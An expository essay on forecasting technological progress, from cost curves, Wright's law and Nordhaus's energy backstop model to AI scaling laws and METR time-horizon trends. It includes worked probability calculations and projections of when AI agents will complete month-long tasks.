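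Their figures for cumulative production are partly guesses, because most records start long after manufacturing did. To fill the gap, they assumed that production had always grown at its later average rate. For milk, which grew by only 0.8% a year, this assumption adds about 125 years' worth of production before the first data point.

Other researchers disagree about which rule is better. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth that found experience curves vastly superior. They also cite work by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee on technologies that improved greatly with hardly any commercial production. The data can't show that production causes costs to fall, since lower prices lead people to buy more, which in turn raises production.

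To get a date from Wright's law, a forecaster must also predict production. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of work on cost curves at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, which has more recently studied how technologies spread. Use of a successful technology typically follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for forecasting such curves with known accuracy. Its 90% range for solar electricity in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold difference, so predicting production can add a lot of uncertainty to a long-range cost forecast. The institute is also starting to collect data on how AI spreads and improves.

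### Rates from patents

A forecaster may need a rate of improvement for a technology that has no long record of costs or performance. Magee, Giorgio Triulzi and others have tried to estimate this rate from patents. They collect a technology's patents, measure features such as how often later patents cite them, and put these measurements into an equation fitted to technologies whose progress is already known.

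*Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) describes an early version of the patent-based equation, which Christopher Benson and Magee fitted to 28 technologies. These technologies improved at rates from 3% to 65% a year, which compound over a decade to gains of 1.3-fold and 150-fold, so even a rough estimate would be valuable. The equation's estimates were close to the observed rates for these 28 technologies, but a stronger test would use technologies that were not part of the fitting. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) extends the patent approach to all technologies, most of which have no directly measured rate to check the estimates against.

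Patents can't provide a rate for a technology that nobody has invented yet. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, reports that a model of the same form as Farmer and Lafond's predicted monthly patent counts for lasers and similar devices better than a standard S-curve did. However, forecasting patent counts is a separate task from forecasting performance.

### Progress in steps

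Unlike a random walk, which changes a little every year, some technologies stay at one level for years and then improve suddenly. Ashish Sood, Gareth James, Gerard Tellis and Ji Zhu proposed a "step and wait" model for this pattern. The forecaster has to estimate how long the waits last and how large the steps are.

Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of a step in any year, and each step multiplies its performance by 1.65. On average, it progresses as fast as a technology whose performance rises steadily by 0.1 a year in natural logarithms, but it has a 33% chance of making no progress over five years. Someone fitting a random walk to five flat years would estimate both the drift and the noise as zero, and would confidently predict that performance will never change. In the step model, performance still has a 26% chance of at least doubling in the next five years and a 62% chance in the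 next ten.

The right model for a forecast depends partly on what is being measured. A record, such as the length of the longest bridge, moves in steps because it stays flat until someone breaks it. Average costs usually change every year, and Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of unusually large shocks in their cost data. This doesn't show that jumps are rare in technology generally, because each of their data series follows one product. When a new product replaces an old one, the improvement doesn't appear as a jump in either series.

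### What cost curves leave out

All these tests use technologies that people had already invented and sold for long enough to leave records, so they exclude projects that failed before reaching the market. Lafond and colleagues also warn that their data come from published studies of experience curves, and that these studies probably favour products that fit the curves.

Cost is also an incomplete measure of what a technology can do. A television from 2000 and one from 1950 each count as one unit, although the later one is far better. Farmer and Lafond argue that adjusting for quality would probably improve the forecasts, but the data rarely exist. The problem is worse for a new capability. For example, a cost curve for long-distance telegrams would not have shown when telephone calls would become possible.

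Structural breaks affect the size of the errors but not the central forecast. Several of the 53 records contain clear breaks, and the hindcasts included them, so a range based on the hindcast errors allows for breaks of the usual size and frequency. The range does not show when a break will happen or in which direction. If AI or anything else made breaks more common, the range would be too narrow.

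Farmer and Lafond recommend using their method alongside expert opinion, and Meng and colleagues have since compared the two approaches on energy technologies.

### Dating a threshold

A cost curve can still predict when a price will cross a threshold. Take the product whose cost falls by 10% a year, and suppose buyers will adopt it widely once its cost halves. Halving lowers the natural logarithm of the cost by 0.69, so the median forecast reaches the threshold in 0.69 ÷ 0.1, or 6.9 years.

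To find the chance that the product will be cheap enough in a given year, we compare the expected fall with the required one and divide by the standard deviation of the forecast:

z = (μτ − 0.69) ÷ (K × √(τ + τ²/m))

In ten years, z is (1 − 0.69) ÷ 0.58, or 0.53. A bell curve has 70% of its area below that point, so the chance is 70%. The table shows the same calculation for other years, with and without shocks that carry over.

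| Years from now | Chance that the cost is below half, independent shocks | The same, with θ at 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 13% |
| 5 | 30% | 35% |
| 7 | 51% | 50% |
| 10 | 70% | 65% |
| 15 | 85% | 78% |
| 20 | 92% | 85% |

With shocks that carry over, there is a 13% chance that the product will be cheap enough within three years and a 15% chance that it will still be too expensive after twenty. A planner who knew only the median of seven years would not see that the possible delay is much longer than the possible head start. A similar calculation gives the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another.

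A curve can only predict when the quantity it tracks will reach a threshold. For example, a curve for the price of computing can predict the year when a training run of a given size will cost less than a given amount. Predicting what the resulting AI system will be able to do also requires an estimate of how capability depends on computing, which has its own errors.

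## Funding, economies of scale and cost against alternatives

The cost curves in those tests use only past costs and, in some versions, production. They tend to work while companies keep paying for research and factories at about the same rate and customers keep buying. To forecast what happens when spending or demand changes, a modeller also needs to know where the money comes from, how cost depends on scale, and what customers could buy instead.

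### Funding as cause and effect

Money speeds up progress by paying for researchers, experiments and equipment, and progress attracts more money. In a foreword to *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987), Thomas Lee compares innovation and economic growth to the chicken and the egg. Ayres observes that venture capital goes to areas where a small research effort may have a large payoff.

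A model that treats funding only as a cause of progress will overestimate what money can do. Suppose an extra $1 billion a year raises a field's rate of progress by one percentage point. Without extra money, field A would improve by 10% a year and field B by 2%. Investors prefer the more promising field and give A an extra $5 billion a year and B $1 billion, so A improves by 15% and B by 3%. An analyst comparing the two would conclude that $4 billion bought 12 points of progress, or three points per billion, which is three times the true effect.

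To avoid this error, researchers look for changes in funding that were unrelated to a field's prospects. For example, they can compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups probably had similar prospects.

The delay between spending money and opening data centres causes a different error. If spending on data centres doubles every year and each centre takes two years to build, companies paid for this year's new centres two years ago, when they were spending a quarter as much. An analyst who divides this year's progress by this year's spending will underestimate the effect of money by a factor of four. The delay also hides a downturn, because new centres will keep opening for two years after investors lose interest.

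The same amount of money can also buy much more progress at some times than at others. Seventeenth-century scientists knew that sailors needed an accurate clock that would work on a rolling ship. The eventual solution was a spring-driven chronometer, but Ayres points out that good spring steel was hard to make until the 1740s. He argues that research is most productive just after such a barrier is removed, then gradually becomes less productive until researchers meet the next one. If he is right, a model that assigns a fixed amount of progress to each dollar will overestimate progress before a breakthrough and underestimate it just after.

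### When spending has to pay for itself

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive AI training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million would cost $1 billion after 2.6 years, $100 billion after 7.9 years and $1 trillion after 10.5 years. Investors will pay such sums only if they expect to earn them back. To break even, a developer that spends $100 billion on a model with a useful life of two years would have to earn an average of $50 billion a year from it, on top of the cost of running it.

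A modeller can make spending depend on expected revenue. Suppose developers spend half of the revenue they expect next year on training, and revenue has been tripling every year. If they expect it to triple again, their spending will triple too. If revenue only doubles and they lower their expectations to match, their spending will grow more slowly.

| | Expected by developers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
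| Revenue this year | 100 | 100 |
| Revenue next year | 300 | 200 |
| Training budget for next year | | 150 |
| Revenue the year after | 400 (revised from 900) | |
| Training budget for the year after | | 200 |

Training spending grows by only 33% even though revenue is still doubling, because developers have to correct their earlier optimism and lower their expectations. A model that assumes a growth rate for spending would miss this slowdown, so some economic models of AI, such as GATE, calculate investment within the model.

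Developers also can't immediately buy equipment that nobody has made yet. Data centres need electricity and grid connections, which can take years to arrange, and AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that only a few companies make. If developers double their spending on memory but suppliers can deliver only 20% more, the average price rises by 67%. A model that converts dollars into computing power at last year's price would instead predict twice as much computing power.

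A shortage of an input can limit AI development even when that input is a small share of the cost. Cottier and colleagues put energy at only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing leading models, so even doubling its price would add little to the budget. But a developer without enough electricity can't run the chips, whatever it is willing to pay. A modeller should therefore track the supply of electricity in megawatts and of memory in numbers of chips, as well as the cost of each in dollars.

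### Size, experience and time

When companies make more of something, its unit cost often falls, for several possible reasons. One is that large plants can be cheaper per unit than small ones. A common rule of thumb in chemical engineering is that the cost of building a plant rises with the 0.6th power of its capacity. A plant with twice the capacity then costs 52% more to build, or 24% less per unit of capacity. Training an AI model has a similar effect because its cost is spread over all the tasks the model is used for. If a developer spends $1 billion on training, that adds $1 to the cost of each task when customers use the model for a billion tasks, and 10 cents when they use it for ten billion.

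Workers and managers may also learn from experience, which accumulates with every unit they make. Costs can fall over time because of advances elsewhere, such as better steel or faster computers, regardless of how much a company produces.

These causes have different effects when production changes. If sales collapse, a company loses the advantage of size but may keep what it has learned. The cost of the product in the earlier example is on course to fall to 37% of today's level in ten years. If production stopped tomorrow, the cost would still fall to 37% if the decline depended only on time, but would stay at 100% if it depended only on experience. If time and experience each accounted for half of the decline in the logarithm of cost, the cost would fall to 61%.

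Past data often can't show which of these forecasts is right, because cumulative production usually grows too steadily for statistical methods to separate experience from the passage of time. In 2014, Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, showed that a simple experience curve will usually exaggerate learning. His argument uses two equations:

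yearly fall in cost = h + b × growth of output

growth of output = z + ε × yearly fall in cost

- h is the fall in cost that would happen without any learning. It includes research, economies of scale and inventions from other industries.
- b is the true effect of experience.
- z is the growth in demand that would happen at a constant price, for example because incomes are rising.
- ε (epsilon) measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price.

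Someone who attributes the whole fall in cost to experience will divide the fall in cost by the growth of output. Solving the two equations gives

apparent effect of experience = (h + b × z) ÷ (z + ε × h)

Suppose h is 3% a year, z is 4%, b is 0.1 and ε is 1. The apparent effect is 0.034 ÷ 0.07, or 0.49, almost five times the true one. A government might use that figure to plan a subsidy that raises cumulative production eightfold. It would expect experience to cut the cost by 64%, but the actual cut would be 19%.

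Nordhaus warns that this error also affects climate policy. Models that calculate the cheapest mix of energy technologies will favour any technology whose learning rate is set too high, because in these models each unit produced now reduces future costs.

### The wartime experiment

To measure learning properly, researchers need a case in which production did not grow steadily and did not depend on price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and orders later levelled off and fell. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting, and a review board noted in 1943 that the criterion in war was "not low costs but victory".

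Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why this is useful. Ford started making it in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. If cost had depended mainly on the current rate of production, it should have risen again.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets, including cost figures from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. They estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with time.

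| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall for each doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit, 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

On average, experience and time contributed about equally to falling costs. After accounting for both, the researchers found that the current rate of output made almost no difference, so they had no convincing evidence of economies of scale. The effect of experience is good evidence that extra demand can reduce costs, though by much less than a simple experience curve suggests.

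The split between experience and time is only approximate. The researchers had to guess how much of each product companies had made before the war, and under other plausible guesses the share due to time is as high as 70%. The contract prices are the weakest evidence. When the researchers allowed each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was large. They also had no monthly figures for research spending, so some of the effect they attributed to experience may have come from research that expanded along with production.

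Factories also acquired much more machinery during the war, which may explain why labour per unit fell so quickly. Lafond and colleagues cite Peter Thompson, who studied Liberty cargo ships and found that new equipment accounted for most of the improvement that earlier researchers had credited to learning. Forecasters should also be careful about applying the averages to a particular product, because some products became much cheaper with experience and others hardly did.

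AI developers have no comparable experiment. The size of their training runs, their experience and the quality of their chips have all grown together.

### What people would use instead

A new technology can work well and still have few users, because buyers compare it with what they already have. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers adopted seed bred by crossing selected lines of maize. Farmers in Iowa switched within a few years in the 1930s, while those in Alabama started about a decade later.

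Griliches fitted an S-curve to the share of maize land planted with hybrid seed in each area:

share = K ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

K is the final share, b measures how quickly farmers switch, and a sets the starting date. He then showed that economic differences between areas explained much of the variation in all three. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies started where they expected the largest sales. Farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. For example, if hybrid seed raises yields by 15%, a farmer who harvests 60 bushels an acre gains nine bushels, while one who harvests 20 gains three. A forecaster who knew only when breeders had invented the method could not have predicted either state's curve.

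In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry proposed a simpler curve for how one technology replaces another. In their model, the new technology's market share divided by the old technology's share, f ÷ (1 − f), grows by a constant percentage each year. If an electric tool had 2% of its market three years ago and has 5% today, the curve implies that it will reach 50% in about nine more years.

When the new technology is still rare, a small error in its measured share can change such forecasts a lot. If the share three years ago was really 3%, the same calculation gives 17 years instead of nine. The curve also leaves out prices, so it can't show what will happen if the old technology becomes cheaper or a third one appears. It can't be fitted until the new technology has some users.

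### A backstop for oil

Nordhaus's *The Allocation of Energy Resources* (1973) included the competing technologies explicitly. He calculated the cheapest way to meet the non-communist world's demand for energy over 200 years, using estimates of each fuel's supply and each process's cost. The calculation depended on a "backstop technology", which he defined as a set of processes that could meet all demand from a virtually unlimited resource. His backstop combined breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use, with electric cars and hydrogen-powered aircraft.

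An expected backstop affects prices long before anyone builds it. The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel now and invest the money, or keep the barrel and sell it later. If oil costs nothing to extract, both choices are equally good only when its price rises at the rate of interest. The price also can't exceed the cost of the backstop once people can switch to it. Therefore

price today = cost of the backstop × e^(−interest rate × years until the switch)

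With a backstop that costs $10 for the same amount of energy and an interest rate of 10%, oil is worth $1 today if the switch is 23 years away and 10 cents if it is 46 years away. News that makes a breakthrough seem closer can change prices and investment immediately, even if the breakthrough never comes. Arnold Packer, one of the economists who discussed the paper, noted that an uncertain backstop gives owners a reason to sell their oil quickly, in case it becomes worthless. Society has an interest in saving the oil, since it will need it if the backstop fails.

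Nordhaus graded each process by its state of development. The costs are in 1970 dollars.

| Process | State in 1973 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from an ordinary (light-water) reactor | In widespread use | 0.86 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Electricity from a breeder reactor | Pilot plants | 1.06 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Oil from shale | Pilot plants | $5.58 a barrel from the richer shale |
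| Oil from coal | In development | $7.62 a barrel |
| Hydrogen-powered cars and aircraft | Speculative | Most expensive form of transport in the model |

In his cheapest plan, the United States would use up nearly all its own petroleum in the 1970s, then depend on imports. Ordinary reactors would take over electricity generation around 2000, and breeder reactors would take over around 2020. Coal and shale would replace oil in transport.

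Most of these changes did not happen on schedule. Congress stopped funding the main American breeder reactor project in 1983, and the country never built a commercial breeder. American oil production reached new records in the 2020s, largely because of fracking, which the model did not include. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled, and that for decades official and expert forecasts were about three times too low.

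The model's most important omission was solar power. Nordhaus left it out because the equipment cost perhaps a hundred times as much as a conventional power station. But solar modules have become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. At that rate, a hundredfold gap in 1973 would close in 44 years, by about 2017. This is only a rough check, because a solar plant also needs land, wiring and installation, whose costs have fallen more slowly. Nobody in 1973 could have known how fast solar prices would fall, but a model covering 200 years should not exclude a technology because of its current price.

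The error arose because Nordhaus assumed that productivity would improve at the same rate in every part of the economy, so one energy technology could never catch up with another. As in World3, the assumption about technical progress largely determined the long-run result.

His short-run conclusions were much less sensitive. When he made the speculative processes and those still in development a hundred times as expensive, the calculated price of refined petroleum in 1970 rose by less than 10%. Robert Solow suggested a harsher test of delaying the intermediate technologies by a century. The model can therefore be useful for pricing oil today even though it is unreliable for predicting what will replace it.

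Another participant, William Poole, said the model would have been far too pessimistic if used in 1929. Nordhaus replied that a predictive model could offer at most a "careful look around the corner", and agreed that people had not foreseen many of the breakthroughs since the war.

### The chance of undercutting a rival

A modeller can combine a cost curve with a rival's price to estimate when buyers will switch. The product in the earlier example has a 70% chance of costing less than half of today's price in ten years. If a rival costs half as much as this product does today and its price stays fixed, the product has a 70% chance of being cheaper than the rival in ten years. This estimate is usually too high, because the rival's price tends to fall too.

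| Rival product in ten years | Chance that buyers switch |
|---|---|
| Costs half of what ours costs today | 70% |
| The same, but buyers switch only to save at least 20% | 56% |
| Also becomes 3% cheaper a year, with a standard deviation of 0.3 | 50% |
| Its makers cut the price to 30% of what ours costs today | 36% |

The third row assumes that the two products' costs vary independently. If both depend on the price of the same material, a shortage will raise both costs and is less likely to change which product is cheaper.

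Price cuts are a serious threat when a rival has a large profit margin. In Nordhaus's figures, new oil fields in the Middle East could produce a barrel for about 30 cents, while the price in January 1974 was around $7. Shale oil, at $5.58, was below that price, but the oil exporters could have undercut it and still made a large profit. A company that invested in shale was therefore betting on the exporters' behaviour as well as on its own technology.

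### The cost of a completed task

For many uses of AI, the alternative is a human worker. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues compared their costs for computer vision (AI that interprets images). They estimated that only 23% of the wages American businesses paid for tasks such systems could do went to tasks that would be cheaper to automate.

One example in the study is a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients, so a system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year. That is much less than the system would cost to develop, install and maintain. A company with a thousand bakers could spread the same development cost over 200 times as many workers, so whether automation saves money can depend on how widely a system is used. However, the study covers systems that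 each business has to adapt to its own task. General-purpose models need less adaptation, so the study's 23% figure describes an earlier stage of AI.

The price of using AI has since fallen very quickly. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. They attributed roughly a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Much of the progress in the highest scores, however, came from models that cost more to run.

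A test score also leaves out the cost of checking the answers and correcting mistakes. If a worker checks every result and redoes the failures,

cost per completed task = AI cost + checking cost + failure rate × cost of human work

Suppose a person does a task for $40. An AI system attempts it for $2 and succeeds 60% of the time, and checking the result costs $10. If the person redoes the tasks the AI fails, the average cost is $2 + $10 + 0.4 × $40, or $28.

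| Change | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|
| None | $28.00 |
| AI becomes ten times cheaper | $26.20 |
| Success rate rises to 90% | $16.00 |
| Checking becomes unnecessary for the same results | $18.00 |

Once an AI attempt is cheap, further price cuts hardly matter, and a forecaster should pay more attention to reliability and checking. Price matters much more when a capability first appears. If a system can do a $40 task reliably but costs $4,000 each time, few businesses will use it. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues measured, its price would fall to $40 in two to three years. At the rate solar module prices fell, the same hundredfold drop would take 44 years. How soon adoption follows a first demonstration can therefore depend on how fast prices fall in that field.

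The cost comparison also affects funding. A demonstration can persuade investors that a market will exist, but developers earn revenue only when customers find the product worth buying. If the price falls more slowly than investors expected, spending on the next generation may decline.

Some users will pay for AI before it becomes cheaper than a worker. A government might pay $4,000 for a task that normally costs $40 if it needs the result in an hour and has no one available to do the work, because the alternative is having no result. A modeller therefore needs a separate cost threshold for each important group of users, and AI can reach the first of these years before it is widely adopted.

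## Extrapolating measurements of AI capability

To estimate when AI will be cheaper than a worker at some task, a forecaster first has to know when AI will be able to do it. Cost curves don't show that, so researchers extrapolate measurements of AI systems, such as how well they predict text, how they score on tests and how long a task they can finish.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. Its training error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and published this formula in 2022:

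loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every next word. Such regularities are called scaling laws.

Their largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text would take about 100 times as much compute and lower the loss to 1.81. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to the uncertainty of picking the next token from 6.9 equally likely options, and a loss of 1.81 to picking from 6.1.

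Developers rely on such formulas because they work. OpenAI, for example, accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But long extrapolations are sensitive to the formula's estimated constants. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated Hoffmann's formula in 2024 and put the unavoidable error at 1.82. In their version, that hundredfold increase in compute yields a gain of 0.09 instead of 0.12.

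### Why skills are harder to predict

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is, say, three-digit addition. A model could become much better at addition without visibly changing the average. So a forecaster who knows that the loss will fall from 1.94 to 1.81 can infer almost nothing from this about which new tasks the model will be able to do.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger models had, which they called "emergent". On one arithmetic test, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then scores rose sharply. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted continued failure.

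Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is p^10.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
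|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady progress in the first column looks like a sudden breakthrough in the second. Schaeffer et al. found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

That dispute is now mostly over, and neither side was entirely right. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tests on which models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a particular value, even with scoring that gave partial credit. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed attempts to predict test performance from scaling laws and found that a simple, predictable trend held in only 39% of cases. Changing the scoring removes only some of the jumps, and it doesn't help a user who needs the whole answer to be right, since a program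 with one wrong line in ten may be useless.

### Predicting test scores

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score by fitting an S-curve that relates past scores to training compute. David Owen of Epoch AI tested this method in 2024 by predicting the scores of models that used ten times as much compute as the models used to fit the curve. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a collection of tests and 18 points for single tests. Errors on single tests partly cancel out in an average, so a forecaster can predict the next model's general ability more confidently than whether it will have a particular skill.

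Scores on some benchmarks help predict scores on others. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation among public models on a set of common benchmarks. A forecaster can project this factor forward and estimate how scores on a harder benchmark depend on it.

Govind Pimpale and colleagues used this two-step approach in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) to forecast the scores of AI agents, which are models run inside a program that lets them take actions such as editing files. In February 2025 they predicted that at the start of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and that agents with little specialised engineering would score 54%. By then, Anthropic had reported 80.9% for its model Claude Opus 4.5, and the same model scored about 74% with a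 bare-bones agent program.

The forecast for the best agents was therefore 6 points too high, and the one for simple agents was about 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they left out recent gains from letting models reason for longer. Their largest error was in the gap between simple agents and the best ones, where they expected specialised engineering to add 33 points and it added about 7.

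Even the smaller error is hard to interpret, because the benchmark was faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%, so a forecast of 87% may have been unreachable through good programming alone.

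### How METR measures time horizons

Most benchmarks have a maximum score, so a trend in the score must eventually flatten even if AI keeps improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure without a maximum, called the time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time people need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

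METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experienced programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Solving the equation for a chance of 80% gives the 80% time horizon:

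80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/b)

If h is five hours and b is 0.7, the 80% horizon is 41 minutes. The same curve gives a horizon of 13 minutes at 90% reliability and 25 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

A five-hour horizon measures task difficulty by how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so an experienced employee might do a "five-hour" task much faster. A 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and success rates on individual tasks vary. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

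### Three doubling times from one series

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

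The first four rows come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks in January. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about 20%, so the 2025 figures are probably a little high.

METR calculated different doubling times from this series depending on the start date: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks also affects the result. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the older task set. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

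Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will complete tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon must double log2(167 ÷ 12) = 3.8 times.

| Doubling time | Time from 12 hours to 167 hours | Date, starting in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.9 years | January 2027 |
| 131 days | 1.4 years | June 2027 |
| 196 days | 2.0 years | February 2028 |

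The starting point is just as uncertain as the rate. With a doubling time of 131 days, the wait is six months if the true horizon was 66 hours and almost two years if it was 5.3 hours. The March correction matters much less. A 20% change in the horizon is about a third of a doubling, which moves the date by one month at the fastest rate and two months at the slowest.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times would affect these results. Counting the people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling times changed by at most 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing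 its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the public data can't rule this out.

A more basic problem is that equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks with a flexible curve in place of METR's straight line. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30, but beyond that, longer tasks were steadily harder. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the fast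 growth in measured time horizons in those years may reflect how difficulty varies across the tasks more than improvement in the models.

### Beyond the longest tasks

In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra used the trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. She calculated that the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours. Recent growth looked faster, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she concluded from Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours that her forecast had been much too conservative.

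Models that good were already difficult to measure. An AI that completes nearly every task in the set would produce much the same data whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable, and in June it described its results for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

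METR addressed this in November with a new set of much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months.

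If a week means 40 hours, the outcome is at the upper end of Cotra's range, and the trend since 2019 was too slow by a factor of two. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in early September, when OpenAI released Astra, implies a doubling time of about four months. That is closest to METR's figure of 131 days, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month around April 2027.

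The November update also included work that requires judgement, and models did poorly on it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check each answer, as in programming and mathematics, but this is much harder when success is a matter of opinion. A trend measured on checkable tasks may therefore not hold for tasks that require judgement.

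### The same measurement on real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the time-horizon chart as evidence that AI will soon replace office workers. METR itself warns against that reading because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. Until recently, nobody outside the AI companies could check how much these factors matter.

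OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rates rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

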